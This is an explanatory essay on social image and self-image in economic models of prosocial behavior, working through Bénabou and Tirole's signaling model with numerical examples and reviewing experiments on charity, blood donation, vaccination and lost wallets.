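# Social image and self-image in economic models of prosocial behavior

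## What an image motive is

Prosocial behavior benefits others at some sacrifice to the person who acts, as in giving to charity, donating blood, voting or returning lost property. Economists long explained it by supposing that people care about one another's welfare. Since about 1990 many have added image motivation, the wish to look good to other people or to oneself. A person's social image is what others believe about her character, given what they have seen her do. Her self-image is what she believes about her own character, given what she remembers doing. The idea goes back at least to 1759, when Adam Smith wrote that people judge their own conduct as an imagined "impartial spectator" would. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) quotes this passage at the start of its model, on which much later work builds.

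### Four motives behind one gift

Suppose a woman gives 100 dollars to a charity that buys books for children. She might care about the children, enjoy giving, want other people to think well of her, or want to think well of herself. Most donors probably have a mixture of these motives, but we can distinguish them by imagining that she has only one and asking what would change the amount she gives.

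If a donor who gives 100 dollars to a children's charity cares only about the children, it does not matter to her who pays. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, write the utility of such a donor as U(x, G), where x is what she spends on herself and G is everything the charity receives. Publishing her name would not change her gift, because her utility depends only on these two amounts. If the government taxes her 10 dollars and gives the money to the charity, she cuts her own gift to exactly 90 dollars, which returns x and G to the levels she chose. Economists call this complete crowd-out. If a stranger gives the extra 10 dollars instead and she pays no tax, she still cuts her gift, but by less than 10 dollars.

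Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, added the pleasure of giving, which he called "warm glow". Utility becomes U(x, G, g), where g is the donor's own gift. A donor who feels only warm glow ignores G. The stranger's 10 dollars leave her gift at 100, because she gets no pleasure from someone else's giving, and a tax lowers her gift only by making her poorer. Part of the case for adding warm glow was that pure altruism fits large charities badly. Andreoni pointed out that under pure altruism the share of people who contribute shrinks toward zero as the economy grows, which is hard to reconcile with the number of people who give to the American Red Cross.

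Ottoni-Wilhelm and his co-authors compared the strength of altruism and warm glow. They paired each of 85 students in Pittsburgh with a child whose home had burned. A foundation gave a fixed sum for the child's books, between 4 and 34 dollars, and the student could add any part of a budget of 40 or 46 dollars. Nobody else was buying that child books. Moving a dollar from the student's budget to the foundation's gift cut the student's own gift by 97 cents when the foundation gave little and by 82 cents when it gave a lot. A mixture of motives would produce this pattern, since another dollar matters less to a child who already has books, but the warm glow from giving it stays the same. From each student's choices, the economists classified 43.5 percent as pure altruists, 38.8 percent as mixed and 9 percent as moved by warm glow alone.

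The drop from 97 to 82 cents is of borderline statistical significance, and it comes from a setting with one child and one donor, which is about as favorable to altruism as one could design. The same estimates imply that for a student with $40, altruism stops mattering at the margin once others have given about $62, an amount most charities passed long ago.

Some of the pleasure of giving seems to appear in toddlers, who are unlikely to be managing a reputation. In *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (2026), 134 children between 16 and 24 months old gave treats to a puppet and, in another phase, to themselves. This comparison helps check whether toddlers simply enjoy doing what an adult asks.

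A donor who wants only the good opinion of others gives nothing to a charity that will never reveal her gift. If she gives 100 dollars, it is because the charity publishes the names of people who give at least that much. If the charity raises the minimum to 150, she either gives 150 or drops out. *What Do Gifts Buy?* (Harbaugh 1995) found a similar pattern at a law school that sorted its donors into published categories, where 64 percent of gifts were exactly the minimum for one of the eight categories. Round numbers and the habit of giving the suggested amount may account for part of the bunching, but donors who cared only about the school's budget would have little reason to give exactly a category minimum.

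The remaining donor wants to believe that she is generous. She cares whether she will remember the gift and what else could explain it, but not whether other people know about it. If her employer deducts the 100 dollars unless she objects, the children get the same books, but she learns little about herself. If she is already certain that she is generous, another gift cannot improve her opinion of herself, so she would stop giving if this were her only motive.

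Self-image differs from warm glow, or the joy of giving, which Bénabou and Tirole treat as a fixed taste. The value of an image depends on what the act reveals, and therefore on circumstances, including how many other people do the same. They suggest that much of what people call warm glow is esteem, whether from others or from oneself. The Pittsburgh experiment cannot rule this out, because its procedure hid each student's gift from the experimenters, unless the student asked for an acknowledgment, but could not hide it from the student.

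Grossman and Levy (2024), in *It’s not you (well, it is a bit you), it’s me*, tried to separate the roles of self-image and social image in the warm glow of giving. They asked 960 online participants to give and simulated being watched for some of them. Simulated observation raised the average amount given but not the likelihood of giving. They infer that self-image matters more for whether people give, and social image more for how much they give. The inference about self-image is indirect, because a person who gives unwatched may simply care about the cause.

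### Types, signals and beliefs

In these models, an image motive requires an audience that is unsure of a person's type, a hidden trait such as her degree of altruism. A signal is an act that observers can see and that some types are more likely to perform than others. Observers use the signal to update their beliefs about her type by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

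Take two types. Half of people are generous and give with probability 0.8. The other half are less generous and give with probability 0.2. Before seeing anything, an observer believes with probability 0.5 that a given woman is generous. Out of 100 such people, 40 are generous and give, while 10 are less generous and give anyway, perhaps because a colleague was standing next to them with the collection tin. So 50 people give, and 40 of those 50 are generous:

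P(generous | gift) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Among the 50 who do not give, only 10 are generous, perhaps people who were short of money that month. Seeing that someone did not give therefore lowers the belief that they are generous from 0.5 to 0.2.

With two types, social image is this revised probability. *Truth, Lies, and Social Ties* (2024), a model of why people share news, likewise defines a sender's image as the receiver's belief that she is the high type. In the donation example, giving raises the woman's image by 0.6 compared with not giving. If she would pay 200 dollars to change others' belief from certainty that she is ungenerous to certainty that she is generous, this gain is worth 120 dollars to her. Averaged over everyone, the belief is still 0.5, so one person's gain in image is matched by other people's losses.

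So far the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 have been assumed. In a full model, people choose whether to give partly for the image, and observers know this. An equilibrium is a state in which each person makes her best choice given what observers will conclude, and observers draw correct conclusions given how people choose.

In an invented example, a gift costs 100 dollars. Helping is worth 50 dollars to a generous person and 10 dollars to a less generous one. Each would pay v dollars to move an observer from certainty that they are the less generous type to certainty that they are the generous type.

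- With v = 60, there is an equilibrium in which the generous give (50 + 60 exceeds 100) and the others do not (10 + 60 falls short). Observers learn each person's type exactly. Economists call this separating.
- With v = 200, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gives. Observers take any refusal as proof of the worse type, so giving keeps the belief at 0.5 rather than 0 and is worth 100 dollars in image, enough to move even the less generous. This is pooling, and a gift now reveals nothing.
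- With v = 120, neither pattern holds. The generous all give, and so does a third of the rest. A gift raises the belief to 0.75, which is worth 90 dollars, and that leaves the less generous exactly indifferent.

The more people want the image, in this example, the less a gift tells anyone.

The observer can also be the person who acted. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people remember what they did better than why they did it. Someone who remembers giving a gift but has forgotten the feelings behind it is in roughly the same position as a bystander and can draw the same inference. Bénabou and Tirole's utility function therefore includes both other people and oneself as observers. The theory of self-signaling starts from a similar idea.

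### Motives that resemble it

People also seek a good reputation for what it will bring them later. The biologist Martin Nowak, quoted in Discover's *Larry David and the Game Theory of Anonymous Donations*, compares reputation to money, because people who are known for helping can get help from others. Like the wish for esteem, this motive works through beliefs about type, and the equations for the two are often identical. Bénabou and Tirole allow the value of reputation to be either instrumental or "purely affective", and Harbaugh lets prestige stand for a pleasure or for better business. Telling the two motives apart requires varying whether the donor will later deal with the people who hear of the gift. If they all live abroad and will never deal with her, she has no practical reason to seek a reputation among them, but she may still want their esteem. Self-image can have a practical use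 too, since a person who trusts her own resolve may persist longer in a difficult task.

Fear of punishment can deter people even when there is no uncertainty about their character. For example, a fine deters a litterer whose habits the whole street already knows. If there is no penalty but witnesses are still present, any remaining restraint has another cause.

Following a rule for its own sake is the hardest of these to separate from self-image. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran online experiments with 14,034 people. In the baseline versions, 55 to 70 percent obeyed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, even though they were anonymous. Obeying an arbitrary rule gives a person little chance to prove that she is kind, but it might still let her think of herself as someone who keeps rules, even when she is anonymous. A cleaner test would keep the rule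 the same and vary how much obeying it reveals to the person about herself.

### Three hard cases

Anonymous gifts are rare, typically under 1 percent of the total according to Bénabou and Tirole. Any of the other three motives may explain them, but social image may matter even here. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018) argue that gifts are "never fully anonymous", because the recipient or a few close friends often find out. Those few learn both that the donor is generous and that she did not need many people to know it.

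In one model, a donor can make her signal clear or bury it, at the risk that observers miss it. If she buries it, she loses some easily impressed observers but wins over some selective ones, who think little of open display. Suppose four in five observers are easily impressed and a buried gift is discovered half the time. Burying the gift is then worthwhile only if she values winning over a selective observer at least four times as much as an easily impressed one. This is a demanding condition, but a donor who cares mainly about her inner circle could meet it. So anonymity does not by itself show that a donor is indifferent to what others think of her.

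A donor who gives 100 dollars and tells one friend has an audience, though a small one. By telling, she also reveals that she wanted somebody to know. If she would have given the same amount had she been unable to tell anyone, she may have welcomed the friend's good opinion, but it was not why she gave. If the friend was already sure of her generosity, telling could not strengthen that belief, and she may have told the story for company.

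A person may return a wallet she found in an empty street even though no one would praise or repay her for returning it, or punish her for keeping it. She may do so out of concern for the owner, because she follows a rule against keeping other people's things, or because she is reluctant to see herself as a thief. The best-known evidence comes from *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), in which research assistants turned in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other counters in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner of 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with about 13 dollars. In the three countries where the team also tried about 94 dollars, the rate reached 72 percent. Staff were more likely to contact the owner when the wallet held more money, which neither the public nor a sample of 279 academic economists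 had predicted on average.

To separate the motives, Cohn and colleagues varied whether the wallet held a key, which is valuable to the owner and useless to the finder. The key raised reporting by 9.2 percentage points, which suggests that finders cared about the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, while a key made no reliable difference to that feeling. Security cameras, bystanders and lost-property laws explained little of the pattern. These results fit a self-image motive, but the evidence for that link comes from survey answers, and people following a simple rule against theft could give the same answers.

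A stranger handed each wallet to an employee across a counter, and so knew who had it. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, adds that the stranger had apparently just chosen not to keep the money, and that the employee may have followed this example. In a comparable study from 1948, by contrast, the finders were alone.

If someone finds a wallet when no one is watching and returns it because she could not otherwise think well of herself, her own approval motivates her as an observer's would. She knows things about her motives that no observer could, but she also wants to judge herself kindly. Whether self-approval can reliably replace the approval of others matters to anyone who depends on honesty that no one can check, including those in AI alignment who hope that pride in its own character could keep an artificial general intelligence honest.

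## How a good deed earns an image

In Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model, a person can care about the cause, money and her image all at once, and she may be paid for a good deed. Observers see what she does and know what it pays, but they cannot see how much she cares about the cause or about money. Her image depends on how much of the deed they attribute to each.

### The utility function

The person chooses a, the amount of the good deed: hours volunteered, dollars given, or just 1 for yes and 0 for no. A sponsor, such as a charity or a government, pays her y for each unit. In slightly simplified notation, she maximizes

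U = (v + m·y)·a − C(a) + x·[α·E(v | a, y) − β·E(m | a, y)]

- v is her altruism, the value she puts on each unit of the deed for its own sake. It combines concern for the result with a fixed joy of giving. In a large group one person barely affects the result, so the joy of giving makes up most of v.
- m is her taste for money, so m·y is what the pay for one unit is worth to her. A negative y means that taking part costs money. A fine for staying away works like a positive y.
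- C(a) is the cost to her in time, effort or discomfort.
- x is visibility, which rises with the chance that others see the deed, the number who hear about it and the time it stays on record. (In the altruism models x was private spending.)
- E(v | a, y) is the observers' average estimate of her altruism once they have seen the deed and the pay, and E(m | a, y) is their estimate of her taste for money. The weights α and β, which cannot be negative, measure how much she wants to look altruistic and how much she wants not to look greedy.

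Her type is the pair v and m. She knows both when she acts, while observers know only how common each type is.

Looking greedy can hurt a person because others avoid greedy partners wherever they cannot check up on them, as in marriage, friendship or public office. Seeming to care little about money may also suggest that a person is rich. Most of the results hold even if β is zero.

If nobody is watching, x is zero and anyone who likes money does more good deeds when pay rises. Neither warm glow nor concern for the cause changes this. An altruist may give less when others give more, but Bénabou and Tirole point out that this response can never make the total fall when pay rises. In their model, only the image terms can cause such a fall.

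### Yes-or-no deeds

Suppose a town asks its residents to spend a morning cleaning the riverbank, and taking part has a cost c. For simplicity, everyone values money equally (m = 1) and the only image they care about is looking altruistic (α = 1, β = 0), so people differ only in v.

Everyone who comes gets the same image, and so does everyone who stays home. The more altruistic therefore have more reason to come, and there is a cutoff type t such that people with v above t come and the rest do not. Observers know this. They take each volunteer to have the average altruism of people above t, and each absentee the average of people below it. The difference is the image gap:

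D(t) = E(v | v above t) − E(v | v below t)

Someone exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so her altruism, her pay and her gain in image must add up to the cost:

t + y + x·D(t) = c

Suppose altruism, v, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the town, and coming has a cost of 0.8, no pay and visibility of 0.4. If nobody were watching, only people with v above 0.8 would come, which is 20 percent of the town. For any cutoff t, average altruism is (1 + t)/2 among those who come and t/2 among those who stay away, so the gap is always 1/2. Coming is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in image. This lowers the cutoff to 0.6, and 40 percent come.

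Honor is how far a volunteer's image rises above the town average of 0.5, and stigma is how far an absentee's falls below it. Volunteers' images now average 0.8 and absentees' 0.3, so honor is 0.3 and stigma is 0.2. The gains and losses cancel, because the 40 percent who volunteer gain 0.3 each and the 60 percent who are absent lose 0.2 each.

If only the keenest 20 percent had come, honor would have been 0.4 and stigma 0.1. People who come to be seen therefore reduce the honor of those who would have come anyway and increase the stigma of staying home. They ignore both effects, which is why Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a government should pay less than the deed is worth to others. Suppose each volunteer's morning is worth 0.5 to the rest of the town. Everyone with v of at least 0.3 should come, since 0.3 + 0.5 covers the cost of 0.8. Image already supplies 0.2, so a reward of 0.3 is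 enough to bring them. A reward of 0.5 would also bring people with v as low as 0.1, even though the total benefit of their coming, 0.6, is less than the cost.

### Substitutes, complements and norms

With an even spread of types, extra volunteers reduce honor by exactly as much as they increase stigma. In other populations one effect outweighs the other.

| Population | Density of types | D(t) | Gap when nearly everyone comes | Gap when hardly anyone comes |
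|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Few very altruistic people | 2(1 − v) | 2 / (3(2 − t)) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Few very selfish people | 2v | 2 / (3(1 + t)) | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When the density falls as v rises, most people have little altruism and the average v is 1/3. If hardly anyone volunteers, observers take a volunteer for one of the rare people with v near 1 and an absentee for average, so the gap between their images is 2/3. If nearly everyone volunteers, a volunteer looks average and an absentee looks close to 0, so the gap is only 1/3. The image gain from volunteering therefore shrinks as more people join, and economists call such deeds substitutes.

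When the density rises, the average is 2/3 and selfish people are rare. The gap grows from 1/3 to 2/3 as more people come, because those still at home look worse. These deeds are complements, since each one adds to the pressure on everyone else. Bénabou and Tirole credit the economist Ian Jewitt with the general result that a falling density always makes D rise with t and a rising density always makes it fall.

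In most real populations, the distribution of types probably has a single peak, with few people at either extreme. Bénabou and Tirole (2025) treat this as the normal case in *Laws and Norms*. The gap in average type between people who do a deed and people who don't is then large when almost everyone or almost no one does it, and small when about half do. If types follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the gap is 1.6 when half of people do the deed and 2.5 when either 2 percent or 98 percent do. Bénabou and Tirole call a deed "respectable" if all but the worst people do it, such as not mistreating one's children, and "admirable" if only the best do it, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Respectable deeds are complements and admirable ones are substitutes. For deeds in between, observers learn little from either choice.

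The slope of the gap, D′, affects how well rewards and fines work. A reward lowers the cutoff by its size times 1/(1 + x·D′(t)), a factor Bénabou and Tirole call the social multiplier. With visibility x = 1, a reward of 0.01 lowers the cutoff by 0.007 in the population with few very altruistic people, at a point where 4 percent do the deed. In the population with few very selfish people, where 96 percent do it, the same reward lowers the cutoff by 0.019. So legal penalties should be more effective at deterring behavior that most people already avoid than rewards are at encouraging heroic acts.

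Adriani and Sonderegger, in *A theory of esteem based peer pressure*, show that these predictions reverse if most people are at one extreme or the other, as in a town of rich and poor households with no middle class. The gap is then widest when the town splits evenly. More generally, a wider spread of types strengthens the image motive, because volunteers join a better group and leave a worse one.

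Excuses reduce the stigma of staying away. Suppose a random quarter of the town never heard about the riverbank. If the cutoff stays at 0.6 in the evenly spread town, absentees average 0.37 instead of 0.3, and stigma drops from 0.2 to 0.13. If employers secretly forced some people to go, honor would drop instead. Excuses make deeds more likely to be substitutes, and hidden compulsion makes them more likely to be complements.

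If complements are strong enough, the same town can settle into either of two norms. This happens, for example, in the population with few very selfish people when visibility is raised to 3 and the cost is 1.9.

- Everyone comes. Observers would take anyone who stayed home for the most selfish type, so coming is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 in image. This exceeds the cost even for a person with no altruism at all.
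- About 41 percent come. The cutoff is 0.77 and the image gain is 1.13, and together they equal the cost. Nobody below the cutoff wants to join, because many decent people also stay home.

The tipping point between the two norms is at about 98 percent attendance. If everyone has been coming and more than 2 percent start to stay away, the stigma of staying away weakens, more people drop out, and attendance falls to 41 percent. A reward of just 0.08 makes the lower norm impossible, so attendance rises to 100 percent and stays there after the reward ends.

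Bénabou and Tirole also use this population as an example, but they misdescribe it for visibility between 1.5 and 6. They call the curve that determines the cutoff, t + x·D(t), "hump-shaped" and conclude that only some people take part under the norm with higher attendance. Their own formula gives a curve that falls and then rises, so everyone takes part under that norm.

Critics of public shaming have long complained that nobody can predict how a crowd will react. *On Esteem-Based Incentives* (Mazyaki and van der Weele, 2018) offers a theoretical explanation. If an authority makes behavior visible enough, the model has several equilibria, some with heavy stigma, and the authority cannot choose which one occurs.

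### Why pay can reduce good deeds

When deeds are yes-or-no and everyone's taste for money is known, pay can weaken the image motive but cannot normally reduce the total number of good deeds. For pay to reduce the total, observers must be unsure how much each person likes money as well as how altruistic they are. Bénabou and Tirole show this with deeds of variable size, such as hours spent on the riverbank. Altruism and taste for money now follow independent normal distributions, and a deed of size a has a cost of a²/2, so the marginal cost is a. For the moment, people care only about looking altruistic (α = 1, β = 0).

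1. Suppose a volunteer expects each extra unit to raise the observers' estimate of her altruism by some amount ρ. An extra unit then brings her v + m·y + x·ρ. She continues until this equals the cost, so a = v + m·y + x·ρ.
2. Observers know the pay and the image motive, which is the same for everyone. They subtract x·ρ from what they see and are left with v + m·y. They know this sum but not how it divides between altruism and money.
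3. With normal distributions, the best guess credits altruism with its share of the variation in the sum:

   ρ = Var(v) / (Var(v) + y²·Var(m))

4. An extra unit raises the sum by one, and so raises their estimate by ρ, as the volunteer expected. This makes it an equilibrium.

Let both variances be 1, so that ρ = 1/(1 + y²). If a woman does two more hours of unpaid work than average, observers raise their estimate of her altruism by 2. At a pay rate of 2, they raise it by only 0.4, because she may like money. This is the overjustification effect, a term from psychology. A reward gives observers a second explanation for the deed, so the deed improves her image less.

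Whether total effort falls depends on how much people like the pay. With visibility of 1 and an average taste for money of 0.3, the average person's effort is her altruism plus the following:

| Pay rate | From the pay itself | From image | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 1.26 |

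A very small payment, up to about 0.16, slightly increases effort because it barely changes how observers interpret the deed. Any pay rate between 1/3 and 3 produces less effort than no pay, and effort is lowest at a rate of about 1.45. Above 3, the sponsor is in effect buying the work, and the image motive has almost disappeared.

Pay also changes who does the work, which the average doesn't show. When pay rises from 0 to 1, each person loses 0.5 from the image term and gains m, her own taste for money. The 42 percent of people whose m exceeds 0.5 work more, and the other 58 percent work less. A sponsor that needs careful or honest volunteers might mind this change even if the total had not fallen.

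These numbers illustrate the mechanism clearly, but they make it seem too easy for pay to reduce effort. An average taste for money of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1 implies that 38 percent of people dislike money. According to the paper, normal distributions allow such implausible values, and a higher average makes them rare. But a higher average also makes pay more attractive, so the image motive must be stronger to outweigh it. In the paper's own example, the average taste for money is 3, and pay reduces effort only if the image weight is above about 23. At a weight of 25, the average person does 29 units of effort without pay, 25 of them for image. Pay therefore reduces total effort in this example only if people volunteer mostly for image.

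Pay is more likely to reduce effort if people also mind looking greedy. Observers learn nothing about a volunteer's taste for money from how much unpaid work she does, but once there is any pay, doing more suggests greed. With the numbers above and a weight β greater than 0.3, even the smallest payment reduces effort. Bénabou and Tirole add that the sensitive point is the level of pay at which the work starts to be profitable. That level is zero only for people with nothing else to do, and it is around 60 dollars for a volunteer who could have earned 60 dollars that morning.

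A volunteer might try to protect her image by refusing payment. If observers are unsure only about her altruism, they learn nothing from a refusal, because volunteers all value the money equally, however altruistic they are. If observers are also unsure how much she values money, refusing could improve her image. But they may then suspect her of vanity, and in some versions of the model nobody refuses.

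### How much the assumptions matter

The observers in this model know the pay, the spread of types and the strength of the image motive, and they discount each deed by exactly the right amount. Real observers may not notice the pay, or may ignore it. If half of them don't discount paid deeds, the image term at a pay rate of 1 is 0.75 instead of 0.5, total added effort is 1.05, and no level of pay brings effort below the unpaid level. Pay still lowers the image term as long as some observers discount paid deeds, but whether it reduces total effort depends on how many do so and by how much.

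People can also be wrong about each other. Bénabou and Tirole cite research in which Saudi men underestimated how many other men approved of wives working outside the home. Researchers can account for such mistakes in the model by replacing the facts about the population with what people believe about it, but they must then measure beliefs as well as behavior.

The model also assumes that everyone admires the same things. In a trade where people respect a hard bargainer, looking fond of money might improve someone's image, so pay could strengthen the image motive. Changing the sign of β would cover this case, but choosing the sign after seeing the result would not explain it. A better approach is to measure the norm separately. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (2021) adds social norms to the 2006 model and tests the extended model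 on blood donation.

The model assumes that people want observers to have a high estimate of their altruism, v, but they may instead want to rank above their neighbors. Adriani and Sonderegger note that the image incentive for a yes-or-no deed then doesn't depend on how altruism is distributed in the population, because ranks are always evenly spread. The gap in average rank between people who do the deed and people who don't is 1/2 for every cutoff, so deeds are neither substitutes nor complements. These effects return if people care more about escaping the bottom ranks or more about reaching the top. Bénabou and Tirole show that the first preference has the same effect as a rising density and the second the same effect as a falling one. A researcher who observes a norm therefore cannot tell whether it comes from the mix of people or from the kind of esteem they want.

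Image also enters the utility function linearly, so a gain of 0.1 is worth the same whether a person's image is good or bad. In a 2005 draft, Bénabou and Tirole explained that this avoids assuming that people either like or fear being found out. Linearity also makes image gains and losses cancel out. If people suffer more from a bad image than they enjoy a good one, making deeds visible leaves them worse off on average, apart from any good the deeds do.

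Observers can subtract the image motive in step 2 only because it is the same for everyone and they know its size. If some people are vainer than others, vanity becomes another possible explanation for a good deed, which limits how much publicity can encourage good deeds.

### Explanations without image

Pay might reduce good deeds even if nobody cared about image. One possible reason is that people take a reward as bad news about the task or their ability. A child whose parents pay her to read may conclude that reading is dull, or that they think she is bad at it. Bénabou and Tirole proposed this explanation in 2003, and their slides for the 2006 paper contrast it with the image explanation. In the 2003 account, the reward still gives some encouragement at first, and most of the damage comes later, when the child is less willing to read again, whereas the damage from a spoiled image is immediate.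 They argue that the 2003 account suits children and employees but not blood donors or voters, because a sponsor has no special knowledge about giving blood that a donor would need to infer from the payment.

Bénabou and Tirole's later work weakens that argument. A sponsor may know more than a donor about how other people behave, and a high reward may suggest that few people will help without it. Their 2025 model includes this effect, and they describe an experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele (2013) in which pairs of players could face penalties for low effort. Effort rose when the experimenter imposed the penalties. But when a third party who had watched an earlier round chose them, players who had worked hard became pessimistic about their partners and worked less. An image motive alone would not produce this difference, because in the 2006 model it doesn't matter who sets the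 reward or why.

Another explanation needs no observers or hidden information. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes a model by Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg in which each person works out a morally ideal level of effort and loses utility in proportion to the square of the gap between her effort and that ideal. Pay can then reduce effort if it lowers the ideal, for example by making her feel that the job is no longer her duty. Bénabou and Tirole object to models that just assume pay weakens moral motivation, because these leave out what observers know and how types vary. That objection is weaker against a model that explains where the ideal comes from. A moral ideal could well also explain good deeds that nobody sees.

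Donors may also believe that rewards use up money the charity could spend on its work, which Bénabou and Tirole call an "eviction effect". Donors who care most about the cause would then value the reward least, and this could look very much like a concern for image. Experimenters can rule out the effect by telling participants that the rewards come from a separate research budget, but a real charity usually cannot.

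The clearest way to separate these explanations of why pay can reduce effort is to vary who knows about the pay. If only the volunteer knows, her social image cannot suffer, but bad news, a lower moral ideal and worry about the charity's budget would affect her effort as before. If effort still falls, self-image also remains a possible cause, because she knows she took the money.

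## When visibility increases good deeds and when it distorts them

Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts that people do a deed more often when it is more visible, as long as observers admire it, but that publicity also has limits and side effects. Researchers usually test these predictions by changing what others can see while keeping the deed and what people give up to do it the same. Knowing how well an outside audience encourages good deeds also helps in judging how well self-approval can substitute for one.

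### Deeds that everyone admires

In *Social Signaling and Childhood Immunization*, Karing (2024) used colored bracelets to show which parents in Sierra Leone had vaccinated their children on time. Children there need five vaccinations in their first year, the last against measles at nine months. In 79 percent of the communities Karing surveyed, people thought parents who didn't vaccinate were negligent. But parents believed that only 48 percent of other parents knew about their own child's vaccinations, so those who vaccinated were getting little credit.

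Karing randomly assigned 120 public clinics to four groups. In two groups, nurses gave each baby a yellow bracelet at the first vaccination and later exchanged it for a green one if the child had received every vaccination so far on time. One group made the exchange at the fourth vaccination and the other at the fifth. In the third group, parents chose either color at the start and the child kept it, so the bracelet could serve as a gift or a reminder, but neighbors couldn't tell from its color whether the child had been vaccinated on time. The fourth group gave out no bracelets.

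Without bracelets, 57 percent of children received all five vaccinations on time. The share was 13 percentage points higher at clinics where a green bracelet marked the fifth vaccination, against measles. It was also 10.5 points higher there than at clinics with uninformative bracelets, so most of the gain seems to have come from what the color showed. The share of children who received the first four vaccinations on time rose by 10 points, although the bracelet would not turn green until the fifth, months later. A bracelet that only reminded parents of the measles appointment would not have had this effect.

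By their first birthday, 78 percent of children in this group had received all five vaccinations, late or not, compared with 69 percent of children without bracelets. About 5 percentage points of this gain remained at age two, though the estimate is imprecise. The program cost about 25 dollars for each additional fully vaccinated child.

When a green bracelet marked the fourth vaccination, the share of children who received four on time rose by only 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is surprising because 74 percent of parents manage it anyway, so failing to do it should look bad. Karing suggests that neighbors had trouble recognizing failure, because a child with a yellow bracelet might be late or just young. They could tell only if they knew the child's age and the vaccination schedule. Excuses similarly reduced the stigma of staying home in the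 riverbank example. Karing's other explanation is that parents thought the fifth vaccination mattered more. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the fifth vaccination is both rarer and more valued than the fourth.

Symbolic prizes can also make a good deed visible. Liang, Tunc and Burtch (2024), in *The Market Consequences of Perceived Strategic Generosity*, cite Lacetera and Macis (2010) on blood donors in an Italian town, who earned medals for reaching set numbers of donations. Donors gave more often just before they reached a medal, but only if the organizers would announce it in the local newspaper and present it at a public ceremony. Medals with and without this publicity marked different totals, however, so the donors close to each kind may have differed in other ways.

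If visibility encourages good deeds, removing it should discourage them. Switzerland's introduction of voting by mail made voting easier, but it also meant that neighbors could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Patricia Funk, which found that overall turnout did not rise and that it fell in small communes. Because the reform changed two things at once, the effect of image can't be measured precisely. But easier voting should have raised turnout, so something else must have pushed it down, and being seen to vote would matter most where people know each other.

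### Pay that others can see

Because pay gives observers a second explanation for a good deed, it should work less well in public than in private. In a laboratory at Princeton, 161 undergraduates had five minutes to raise money for a charity by pressing two keys in turn. Some could also earn the same amount for themselves. Some worked in private, while others had to tell everyone in the room afterwards which charity they had worked for, how much they had raised and whether they had earned money too. Students who worked for the American Red Cross pressed this many pairs of keys on average:

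| | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| No pay for the student | 517 | 900 |
| Pay for the student | 737 | 814 |

An audience raised effort by 383 pairs when students were unpaid, but by only 77 when they also earned money. Pay raised effort by 220 pairs in private and lowered it by 86 in public, though the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers found that a limit on how fast students could press did not explain the result. Each of the eight groups had only about 20 students, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The result supports the claim that pay weakens the image benefit of doing good, but it does not show that pay reduces total effort.

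Liang and her co-authors cite a similar finding from outside the laboratory. Carpenter and Myers (2010) found that payments encouraged volunteer firefighters to take part, but less so when other people could see the payments.

Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Some could earn about $7, and some of those people could give the money to a cancer charity.

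| | No pay | About 7 dollars | 7 dollars, with the option to give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who agreed | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men who agreed | 28% | 37% | 33% |

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women care more than men about seeming compassionate. If so, the model predicts that women will volunteer more without pay and respond worse to being paid. This explanation also fits the recovery in the last column, where a woman could show that she wasn't doing it for the money. A simpler theory, that women are more altruistic, would explain the first column but not the second. But the experiment had only about 40 people per cell. It also varied the pay rather than the audience, so the women may have been protecting their opinion of themselves as much as their reputation.

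Pay can also replace one group of volunteers with another. A 1973 study by William Upton, cited by Bénabou and Tirole, found that paying for blood attracted new donors while regular donors gave less. Charities that send thank-you gifts seem to avoid this problem because they tend to choose cheap items, such as mugs and umbrellas, that hardly anyone would donate to get. A donor who uses the mug can display the charity's logo without appearing to have given for the gift.

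All of this assumes that observers discount a deed when they see a selfish reason for it. Liang and her co-authors tested this assumption using a February 2022 sale of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership for pieces of art, that raised money for Ukraine. Anyone could see on a public ledger whether a buyer later offered her certificate for resale. More people tried to buy than could, and random processing delays helped determine who succeeded.

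Buyers who put their charity NFT up for resale then received about 15 percent less for the other NFTs they sold, and the penalty was larger for those with more followers. Buyers who kept theirs did slightly better than people who had failed to buy. The delays made buying close to random, but buyers chose whether to resell, so those who did may have been short of cash and sold everything cheaply. This explanation is less likely because Liang and her co-authors found no such penalty in a collection unrelated to charity. They also varied the resale at random in an online scenario, and participants were less willing to trade with a donor who tried to resell at a profit.

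The damage that pay does to a person's image should also depend on what people think of the pay. The 2006 model assumes that looking interested in a reward is always bad for a person's image. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* replaces this assumption with a norm that can be favorable or unfavorable and differs between countries and types of reward. Its evidence comes from a survey of 26,192 people in 28 European countries, 38 percent of whom had given blood at some time. Respondents approved more of rewarding donors with time off work than with money.

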